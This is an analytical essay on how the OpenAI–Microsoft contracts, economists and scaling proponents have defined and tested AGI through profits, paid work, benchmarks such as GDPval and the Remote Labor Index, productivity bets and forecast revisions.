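"Economically valuable" is the least stable of the three, because prices change once a machine can do the work. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth $60 of every $100 in the economy, and competition then cuts their price by 90 percent. If people buy the same amount as before, those tasks are now worth $6 out of $46, or 13 percent. The AI would have met the definition before prices fell but not after.

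Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also notes that it may be impossible to measure such an ability without putting the system to work, and that legal or ethical objections may slow the system's use. For example, if hospitals aren't allowed to use an AI nurse, nobody will find out how it compares with human nurses.

Careful drafting could fix much of this. For example, the definition could list occupations, weight them by 2018 wages, and set a standard of quality and cost for each. Researchers have since built tests of paid work along these lines, but OpenAI wrote the charter as a statement of principles, which did not need to be so exact.

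The charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This includes a probability and a period, which most statements about AGI lack. But OpenAI named nobody to estimate the probability, so it could reject a rival's own estimate, and it would itself decide whether the rival was safety-conscious.

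### 2019: OpenAI decides

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) described AGI differently from the charter, as a system that could master a field to world-expert level and master more fields than any one person. A system could meet one description without meeting the other. It could master every science but be unable to do most paid work, much of which is physical, or it could beat the average worker at most jobs without being a world expert in anything.

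The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, the contract requires a single system that outperforms humans at most of this work, while a collection of specialized programs could satisfy the charter. Marcus made the same change to his offer to Musk, which also made that test considerably harder.

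OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. No procedure for contesting a declaration is publicly known, so Microsoft would presumably have had to sue.

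The agreement gave OpenAI money and computing power while letting it withhold AGI, its most important future technology, from Microsoft. Microsoft got early access to everything else, and in 2019 the AGI exception probably looked like a small concession. As the models improved, the agreement gave OpenAI a growing reason to declare AGI early, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried it would do so.

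### 2023: a $100 billion threshold

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in 2023 and did not disclose it. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported the agreement's definition of AGI, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Those profits came to about $100 billion.

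The reports differ on how the profit threshold fitted with the older definition. The Decoder describes it as an additional condition, so AGI had to outperform people at most work and also earn the profits. This would protect Microsoft by delaying the point at which a system counted as AGI. Ticong describes the threshold as an alternative, so Microsoft could lose access either after a declaration of AGI or once the technology reached the threshold. The word "only" in The Information's account favours The Decoder's reading.

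The threshold is not a reliable test of general intelligence, because a narrow system could meet it and a general one could miss it. A program that only chooses advertisements could meet it by earning $10 billion a year for ten years, since the reported wording sets no time limit. A system that can do any job would earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away, and might earn little if OpenAI sold it, because a rival with an equally good system could force the price down towards cost.

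Because the definition uses the words "ability to generate", OpenAI could argue that a free system qualifies if it would have earned $100 billion when sold. The accounts alone couldn't settle that. Somebody would have to estimate what the system would have earned, at what price and against which competitors, and the two parties would have had opposite incentives in making that estimate.

Other industries have faced the same choice. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms led to lawsuits, including a five-year dispute over a 2008 storm, and the industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly tie payments to whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date. Wind speed is also a proxy, since high winds can do little damage,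 but wind is at least a main cause of the damage. Profit is a weaker proxy for general AI because it depends on prices, costs and competition as much as on what a system can do.

The threshold makes more sense as a repayment condition, and evidence from the Musk trial supports this reading. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A witness for Musk put the total for all investors at $275 billion. The reported $100 billion threshold is much closer to Microsoft's $92 billion, which suggests that it mostly measured whether Microsoft and a few other early investors could get their full return.

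Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of inflation. If the definition of AGI followed the target, the profits required to meet it would have doubled in less than four years, whatever happened in AI research.

Microsoft gained most from this stage. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could hardly meet a test of actual profits before then. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites a later projection that between 2026 and 2030 OpenAI would spend nearly $280 billion more than it took in. Much of that is investment in computing, which reduces profit only gradually. OpenAI got further funding and could still base an argument on its systems' "ability".

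It is less clear what Microsoft could still lose under the AGI clause. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. But The Decoder reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's planned restructuring because it wanted the clause removed, which suggests that the clause could still hurt it.

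By then, OpenAI executives, including its head, Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to people cited by OODA Loop. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each man's view of the technology also suited his company's interests under the contract.

### October 2025: a panel without names

The companies settled that dispute in October 2025. Microsoft accepted the restructuring and received about 27 percent of the new company, worth some $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI, which has a stake in the outcome, therefore no longer makes the final decision, but it still controls the timing, since the announcement gives Microsoft no way to start the process.

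If the panel had verified a declaration of AGI, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. OpenAI expected roughly $36 billion of revenue for 2026, according to SmartAsset, so the payments would come to about $7 billion that year. Microsoft would have lost the payments, its exclusive license and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But because it now owned 27 percent of OpenAI, each dollar of lost payments would have cost it roughly 73 cents.

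In return, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within compute limits set well above the largest training runs of the time. These limits gave the companies a measurable term related to AGI for this one purpose, though compute measures the resources used to build a model rather than its abilities.

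OpenAI and Microsoft published nothing about who would sit on the expert panel or what standard it would apply. A week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no definition, criteria or names, and none appear to have become public since. The contract may have included these details, but outsiders know much more about Kurzweil and Kapor's $20,000 bet, whose rules for choosing judges are public. A panel's independence depends on who appoints it, and without an agreed standard the experts would have had to decide for themselves what "most" and "outperform" meant.

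Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Reuters reports that he also said on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Unlike the podcast remark, a formal declaration would have gone before the expert panel, and OpenAI does not appear to have made one.

### February 2026: "unchanged"

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding, including money from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

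Outsiders could not tell which definition that was. The profit threshold had referred to the maximum profits that early investors could claim, but the 2025 restructuring replaced those claims with ordinary shares. The companies must have dropped the threshold, rewritten it as a fixed sum or kept a reference to claims that no longer existed. The same parties kept the powers to declare and verify that general AI had been reached, and each side still stood to gain what it had before.

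Amazon's investment in OpenAI may contain a similar condition. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion at first and $35 billion more if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. GeekWire later found that the milestone is redacted in the filing on the deal, so its link to AGI is unconfirmed. If the report is right, OpenAI would again profit from reaching AGI, this time by receiving money rather than keeping it.

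### April 2026: dates and caps

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. Its payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
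| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | On any cloud |

Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Foley (2026) read the wording the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are probably right about the payments and the exclusive license. The research rights are less certain because OpenAI did not mention them, and they may still end if a panel verifies AGI before 2030. Apart from those rights, nobody needs to declare AGI or has a reason to contest a declaration.

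OpenAI got a limit on its payments to Microsoft and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and the payments it received would continue even if general AI were declared.

Ordinary bargaining explains much of this. OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google, so the amendment partly approved existing practice. Analysts quoted by Foley thought that the amendment would ease regulators' concerns about Microsoft locking in customers, and that Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value a company whose largest obligations could be ended by an unnamed panel's decision.

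The weak definition probably mattered too, because it caused much of that uncertainty. The companies tried to repair the clause twice, first with a sum of money and then with a panel, before replacing it with terms that an accountant can check. If AGI were as easy to observe as a drug approval, they could have kept the condition and negotiated only its price.

Outsiders can infer little from the clause's removal about how soon either company expected AGI. Suppose OpenAI expected to pay Microsoft $40 billion through 2030 and saw a 25 percent chance that a verified declaration would save it half of that. The clause would then be worth $5 billion to OpenAI. If Microsoft put the chance at 5 percent, it would give up only $1 billion to remove the clause, and the two could not have agreed on a price for this term alone. Their agreement suggests that their estimates were closer than their public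 statements, or that the value of certainty and the other concessions made up the difference. The size of the cap would help to show which explanation is right, but the companies left it unspecified, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

A verified declaration would not have settled the scaling dispute either, because no reported version of the definition required the system to be a product of scaling. OpenAI's mission statement still includes AGI, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the company's new principles emphasize it less than the 2018 charter did. When Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that September, the remark no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

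## Employment, paid work and growth as tests

OpenAI's charter defines general AI by paid work, an idea older than OpenAI itself. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Later proposals have used business profits and economic growth as tests.

### Nilsson's employment test

In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson described a test that AI programs must pass by being able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress towards human-level AI would then be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, although people do all of these jobs, and his answer was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

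*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) takes its examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample of 22 includes paralegal, proofreader, marriage counselor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. At least eight of the 22 are manual, so a program without a body could score no more than 64 percent on the sample. Anyone who uses AGI to mean only intellectual work would have to remove the manual jobs before using the list as a test.

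*What is AGI?* (2013), from Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, records Nilsson's qualification that a job counts toward the test if employers could automate it, even if they haven't. One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The qualification keeps wages, laws and cautious managers from affecting the result. But it also rules out the easiest evidence, payroll records, because they show only who does a job now.

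MIRI suggested a test based on a fixed list of important jobs, with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's license. The standard is a little unfair because no single person could pass every exam. MIRI answered that a machine with general intelligence should be able to train for each job much faster than a person can.

Passing an exam is not the same as holding the job, so the exams would share the weakness that Caplan's reader noticed in his economics midterms. Nilsson also wrote of "programs" in the plural, so a collection of specialized programs could pass, as it could under OpenAI's charter. MIRI's example of a narrow solution is Google's driverless car, for which the company first mapped almost every road in great detail. To test generality, the examiners would have to require one system to learn all the jobs, including some its developers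 had not prepared it for.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published tests similar to Nilsson's but limited to work done on a computer. Their results look contradictory at first.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, all of OpenAI, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a precise request and the necessary files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

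For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a person and by the models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, and Claude on layout and other visual aspects. Because OpenAI's researchers published a test that a competitor's model won, the test is harder to dismiss as advertising.

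The 47.6 percent includes ties, so it is slightly further from equality than it looks. If graders called a tenth of all comparisons a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 55 percent. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, and the blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mainly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used whole projects instead in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and product design. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

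Trained evaluators then judged whether an AI agent's work was at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. That score and the GDPval scores are for systems from autumn 2025, before any of the 2026 models, so they don't show the present limit.

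Models of the same generation came close to experts on GDPval but failed almost completely on the freelance test, partly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval favours activities common to many professions, such as writing and web research, while freelancers are often hired for design, video or audio.

The size of the job also affects the score. If a project has five independent parts and a model has a 47.6 percent chance of matching the professional on each, it will match the professional on all five only 2.4 percent of the time. The closeness to 2.5 percent is a coincidence, and the parts of a real project are not independent, but the example shows that both scores can be right. The Remote Labor Index also favors the professional, because the freelancers supplied only projects they had completed successfully. A second freelancer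 given the same brief would sometimes fail.

The two scores also imply very different savings. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who tries the model first, checks the result, and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, the expected time is

review time + (1 − chance of success) × time to do the job

If reviewing the model's work takes an hour and a person does the task whenever the model fails, a seven-hour task takes about 4.7 hours on average at a success rate of 47.6 percent, a third less than without the model. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, a 28.9-hour project takes about 29.2 hours, so trying the model wastes time. A model can therefore be very useful to an office worker while replacing almost no freelancers.

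A study of text-based tasks by the MIT researchers Mertens and Thompson falls between the two tests. They estimate that in spring 2024 models succeeded at about half of the tasks that take people three to four hours, and that by the third quarter of 2025 this had risen to about 65 percent. If the trend continues, models would complete most text-related tasks 80 to 95 percent of the time by 2029. Others can check this prediction because it gives a date, but it only requires work of "minimally sufficient" quality, which is a lower standard than matching an expert.

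None of these tests covers the part of a job that involves finding out what needs doing. GDPval gives the model the full context in the prompt, and scores fall when the researchers leave some of it out. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* calls what is missing "messiness", meaning ambiguous instructions and a setting where the outcome matters more than the steps. A perfect score on both tests would not show whether a model could work as one of Nilsson's receptionists.

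### A million dollars and 10 percent growth

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes the steps from a Bloomberg report. The AI must research a business opportunity, produce blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, and sell the product on Amazon or Walmart's website.

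Suleyman meant this test to detect "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that set goals and achieve complex tasks with little human help, rather than AGI, which he considered a distraction. He expected an AI to pass within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), and thought the consequences for the world economy would be "seismic". No AI appears to have publicly passed the test by the summer of 2025, so he was probably wrong about the date.

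Language Log objected that many intelligent people would refuse to play this game or would be bad at it. The commenter Kenny Easwaran replied that the test isn't really about intelligence, and that anything that can *reliably* multiply money by ten will soon have a great deal of power. That seems the best argument for the test, but Suleyman's wording requires only one success. Another commenter pointed out that novelty products nearly always fail and occasionally make a fortune. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding by luck alone, a hundred attempts would cost $10 million and have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one winner. A better version would fix the number of attempts in advance and count the money lost in the failures.

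In 2025 Nadella told Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". He argued that if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, it should produce that kind of economic growth. An economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years, compared with more than 23 years at the world's usual rate of about 3 percent.

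Nadella also mentioned growth of 5 percent after inflation in developed countries, a much lower threshold. Advanced economies passed it in 2021, when they were recovering from the pandemic, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI. Caplan and Barnett avoided this problem in their growth bet by comparing output with its previous peak. Nadella could do the same, or require fast growth for several years in a row.

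Here is how the three proposals answer the five questions.

| Question | Nilsson | Suleyman | Nadella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | None | Two years, as a forecast | None |
| Measure | Share of jobs a machine could do acceptably | $100,000 becomes $1 million | World growth of 10% |
| Judge | None named | The market, plus someone to check for human help | Statistical offices |
| Who loses | At a high share, anyone who called human-level AI impossible; at a low one, anyone who says it is here | After two years without a pass, Suleyman | While growth is slow, anyone who says AGI has transformed the economy |
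| Scaling or progress in general | Progress in general | Progress in general | Progress in general, or growth from other causes |

Nadella had a reason to favor a demanding standard, because when he spoke, Microsoft could still have lost its rights if AGI were declared. Microsoft's spending was also modest for a company expecting 10 percent growth soon. Patel pointed out that such growth would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and asked why Microsoft was not investing $800 billion instead of $80 billion. Nadella replied that supply has to match demand, and that companies would find it hard to change how they work.

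That answer is sensible for an investor, but it also shows why slow growth would not prove that AGI had not arrived. A general AI without good robots could design houses far faster than anyone could build them.

### Brynjolfsson and Gordon on the 2020s

Two economists have bet on a smaller change in growth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford is optimistic about new technology, while Robert Gordon thinks the slow growth of recent decades may be permanent. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Brynjolfsson bet that US productivity (output per hour of work) in private nonfarm business would grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the bet on Long Bets, which also hosts Kurzweil and Kapor's bet.

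The bet is for $400, and Brynjolfsson calls it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Marketplace reported that productivity rose 2.7 percent in 2024, compared with an average of 1 to 1.5 percent since the early 2000s.

To win, Brynjolfsson needs output per hour to be about 19 percent higher at the end of 2029 than at the start of 2020. By the third quarter of 2026, exactly two thirds of the period had passed. What the remaining third requires therefore depends on the average so far in a simple way:

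required average ≈ 3 × 1.8% − 2 × average so far

| Average growth up to the third quarter of 2026 | Average needed until the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2.2% | 1.0% |

Small differences in the official figures matter because each tenth of a point in the average so far changes the average growth Brynjolfsson needs over the rest of the decade by two tenths. The government also revises these figures, so a close result could change after the decade ends. At an average of 2.2 percent so far, Brynjolfsson would win even if growth fell back to the bottom of its recent range.

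In April 2026 he was "not yet claiming victory", according to a friend and co-author in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. An August 2026 copy of the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* showed a 66 percent chance that he would win, but only 14 people had made forecasts.

The terms are among the clearest in the dispute, with a date, a number and an official source, but they are a very weak test of general AI. The United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s without it, and Gordon expected the pandemic to raise productivity a little because firms had to digitize and reorganize. Nearly three years of the decade had passed before ChatGPT came out. If Brynjolfsson wins, Gordon will have been too pessimistic about growth, but AI may be only one of the reasons growth was faster.

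### Adoption, jobs and revenue in 2026

More direct evidence comes from firms that use AI, from the workers most exposed to it and from the companies that sell it.

AI adoption is rising, but most US firms still don't use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question. Large companies are further along in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

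AI may already be affecting young workers' employment. The Argument cites research that found a 16 percent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming, relative to the least exposed. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent.

This pattern fits the GDPval results quite well, if employers tend to give beginners the small, well-defined tasks that models do best. But employers might also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, or because an industry such as software hired too many people earlier. In the update, the researchers found no general loss of jobs. If a machine could do most jobs as well as people, it would soon threaten older workers' jobs too.

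Developers' revenue has grown much faster than either. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and $40 billion by August 2026, according to the Business Times. Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Together the two companies bring in more than $105 billion a year, about 0.1% of a world economy that Patel put at roughly $100 trillion. But revenue, like the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft once used, is a poor sign of generality, since a narrow system could earn a lot and a general one little.

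Economists who study productivity are cautious about AI's effects. Syverson (2026) finds convincing evidence that AI has raised productivity in particular businesses, but says that for the whole economy "we do not yet know for sure". Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that helps people invent other things. They take this as a sign that productivity will grow faster in the future, which is a weaker claim than saying that faster growth has already begun.

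### How long can an effect stay invisible?

The usual explanation for the weak economic evidence is that adoption lags behind capability. Patwardhan and colleagues give electricity, aircraft and computers as examples of inventions that took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and procedures had to change. They built GDPval partly to measure what models can do before they are widely adopted.

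A rough calculation shows how slow adoption can make AI's capabilities hard to detect in productivity data. Suppose AI can halve the working time on tasks that make up 40 percent of all hours worked. If firms use it for a tenth of those tasks, total hours fall by 2 percent for the same output. Spread over four years, that adds about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is easy to miss because growth varies by more than that from year to year. If firms use it for half of those tasks, it adds about 2.7 points a year, which would be obvious in the data.

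The argument on Nadella's side is that a capability with no measurable economic effect would fall short of what the developers promised. They spoke of an industrial revolution and of a country of geniuses, either of which should show up in economic statistics. The comparison with electricity also weakens as the claims grow. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, but a machine as flexible as a person should be able to take over a job much as a new employee does, by reading the files and asking colleagues. Patel uses similar reasoning in his own criteria for paid work.

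This reply seems right about strong claims. Someone who says that AI can already do most jobs better and more cheaply than people has to explain why so few employers have acted on this, and the explanation gets harder to believe each year. Laws can explain why hospitals and courts haven't, but not why thousands of small online businesses haven't, since they could start using such a system tomorrow. The reply is much weaker against the narrower claim that models do many defined tasks well and are improving quickly.

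The lag can also be tested without waiting for national statistics. If slow adoption is the only obstacle, firms that have reorganized their work around AI should already be outperforming similar firms that haven't. McKinsey's flat profit figure is weak evidence against this, though it comes from a survey and includes firms that have barely started. A better test would choose matched firms in advance, record which of them give whole jobs to AI, and compare their output per hour two years later.

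## What proponents of scaling said would change their minds

Several people who expect scaling to produce AGI have said in advance what would make them less confident. Some named events that would delay it, such as a war over Taiwan. Others implied a date after which they would no longer expect it soon. In 2020, Gwern demanded that critics of scaling name a result that would make them give up their theory. At first sight, this kind of condition is the rarest among proponents.

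### Wars, recessions and a shortage of text

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), written on GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern listed what could go wrong over the next two years. Hostile researchers might block projects, and investors might stop paying. Gwern thought the field could make up for such delays because hardware would keep improving during them. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be worse, since it could destroy the factories that make most advanced chips. In that case, Gwern wrote, AGI forecasts for 2029 could be discarded.

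Amodei gave a similar list in November 2024, when he told Lex Fridman that extrapolating the trend would bring powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. He said developers might run out of data or fail to build large enough computing clusters, or a war might stop the supply of chips from Taiwan. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he attributed part of his remaining doubt to events like these and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that if language models had created little economic value by 2030, the reason would be poor reliability.

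A war can't count as evidence against scaling, though anyone can observe one and a forecast should allow for it. If the chip factories burn down, believers and skeptics will both expect slow progress, so slow progress afterwards gives no reason to prefer either side.

A shortage of data is harder to classify, because Amodei treats it as a possible delay while Gwern had counted it among the ways the whole idea could fail. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, in which the Skeptic warned that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Patel himself gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the Skeptic was right.

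Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and on text that models write. Progress has continued, so anyone who expected a shortage of human text to end it was wrong. But someone who defines scaling as training on more human text could say scaling stopped, and neither Amodei nor Patel had said beforehand which definition would apply.

### This decade or much later

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." Because he claimed only that this was plausible, no outcome in 2027 would refute the claim. However, the essay also contains an argument that commits him to revising his view.

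1. A model's abilities depend on effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Nobody knows how many more tenfold increases in effective compute AGI needs, so a forecaster should spread the probability over those increases rather than over calendar years.
3. During this decade, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Larger training runs and better algorithms each supply about half of that.
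4. Much of this growth can happen only once. A company can go from spending millions on a training run to spending hundreds of billions, but hardly anyone could go far beyond a trillion. Chip designers can likewise switch from general-purpose to specialized chips only once.
5. Growth will therefore be much slower from the early 2030s.

So AGI is most likely to arrive in the late 2020s, and if it doesn't, it may be a long way off.

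Suppose AGI needs between zero and twelve tenfold increases beyond GPT-4, with every amount in that range equally likely. If developers achieve one a year from 2023 to 2030, they complete seven, and AGI has a 58 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Each of those years adds about 8 percentage points to that chance. If growth then slows to one tenfold increase every four years, each later year adds only about 2 points. Someone who has seen no AGI by 2030 should then move the median date to 2040.

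This is one of the better conditions in the dispute, because the revision follows from the argument and has an approximate date. But it exempts the first premise from revision, and that premise is close to the scaling hypothesis itself. If AGI hasn't arrived after seven tenfold increases, the only conclusion drawn is that AGI needs more of them. A reader who isn't already convinced should also become less confident in the premise. Suppose the reader gives the premise a 50 percent chance of being true, and gives AGI by 2030 a 58 percent chance if the premise is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the reader's confidence in the premise should fall to about 31 percent. Aschenbrenner conceded elsewhere in the essay that a shortage of data could make progress stall, but he named no result that would show it had.

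The deadline also depends on compute growing as fast as he expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth is likely to slow soon. Investors who are unsure of the returns will pay for one moderate step and see what it earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to go from first plans to finished product. In the example above, if growth halved from 2027, developers would reach only five and a half tenfold increases by 2030, and the chance of AGI by then would be 46 percent, so its absence would be less surprising. Aschenbrenner could avoid this problem by stating his deadline as an amount of effective compute instead of a year.

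### Patel's taxes and his video editor

Patel accepts much of this argument. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he wrote that AGI would come "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower probability per year. He also gave two dates at which he would take an even bet.

- By 2028, AI can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. It has to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority.
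- By 2032, AI can learn any white-collar job while doing it, as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, for instance, an AI video editor would know his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

He chose learning on the job because of his own experience. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. A new employee might start no better but would improve with feedback, whereas the model forgot what it had learned after each session.

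In the same essay, Patel reported that two friends at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected reliable computer-using agents by the end of 2026, which he doubted. By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown an agent doing a job like his taxes unaided. But Patel and his friends had not agreed on a test, and people could disagree about what counts as "reliable".

Accountants already know how to check the work in the tax criterion. Its weakness as a refutation criterion is that Patel gave it even odds. If he thinks an event has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2028, he should be no more surprised if it doesn't happen than if it does. He would learn more from a very early success. He could have made failure more informative by also naming the year by which he was 90 percent sure the event would happen, and saying what he would conclude if that year passed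 without it.

In December 2025 he added a revenue criterion. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could replace them, customers would be willing to pay AI companies trillions. He rejected slow adoption as an explanation for lower revenue, because hiring a digital worker would be less risky for firms than hiring a person. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is still far below that level, but if it grew fivefold a year from about $105 billion, it would pass $2 trillion within two years.

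Patel also admitted to moving the goalposts. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. He thought it reasonable to conclude that such work involves more than he had realized. He may be right, but Marcus says the same when a model passes one of his tests. Unlike Marcus, Patel said his earlier criterion had been wrong.

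In 2023, Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 70 percent but did not say what would lower his estimate. By 2025 it was 60 percent, according to the Limitless Podcast, and nobody can tell whether he followed a rule in revising it.

### How AI Futures revised its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the next few years. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence toward the end of that year. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was a year later than the scenario, and some of his co-authors' medians were later still. Their forecasts would therefore not have been shown wrong if 2027 passed without these events.

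The scenario was detailed enough to grade easily. In February 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. Observer (2026) reported that the group now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

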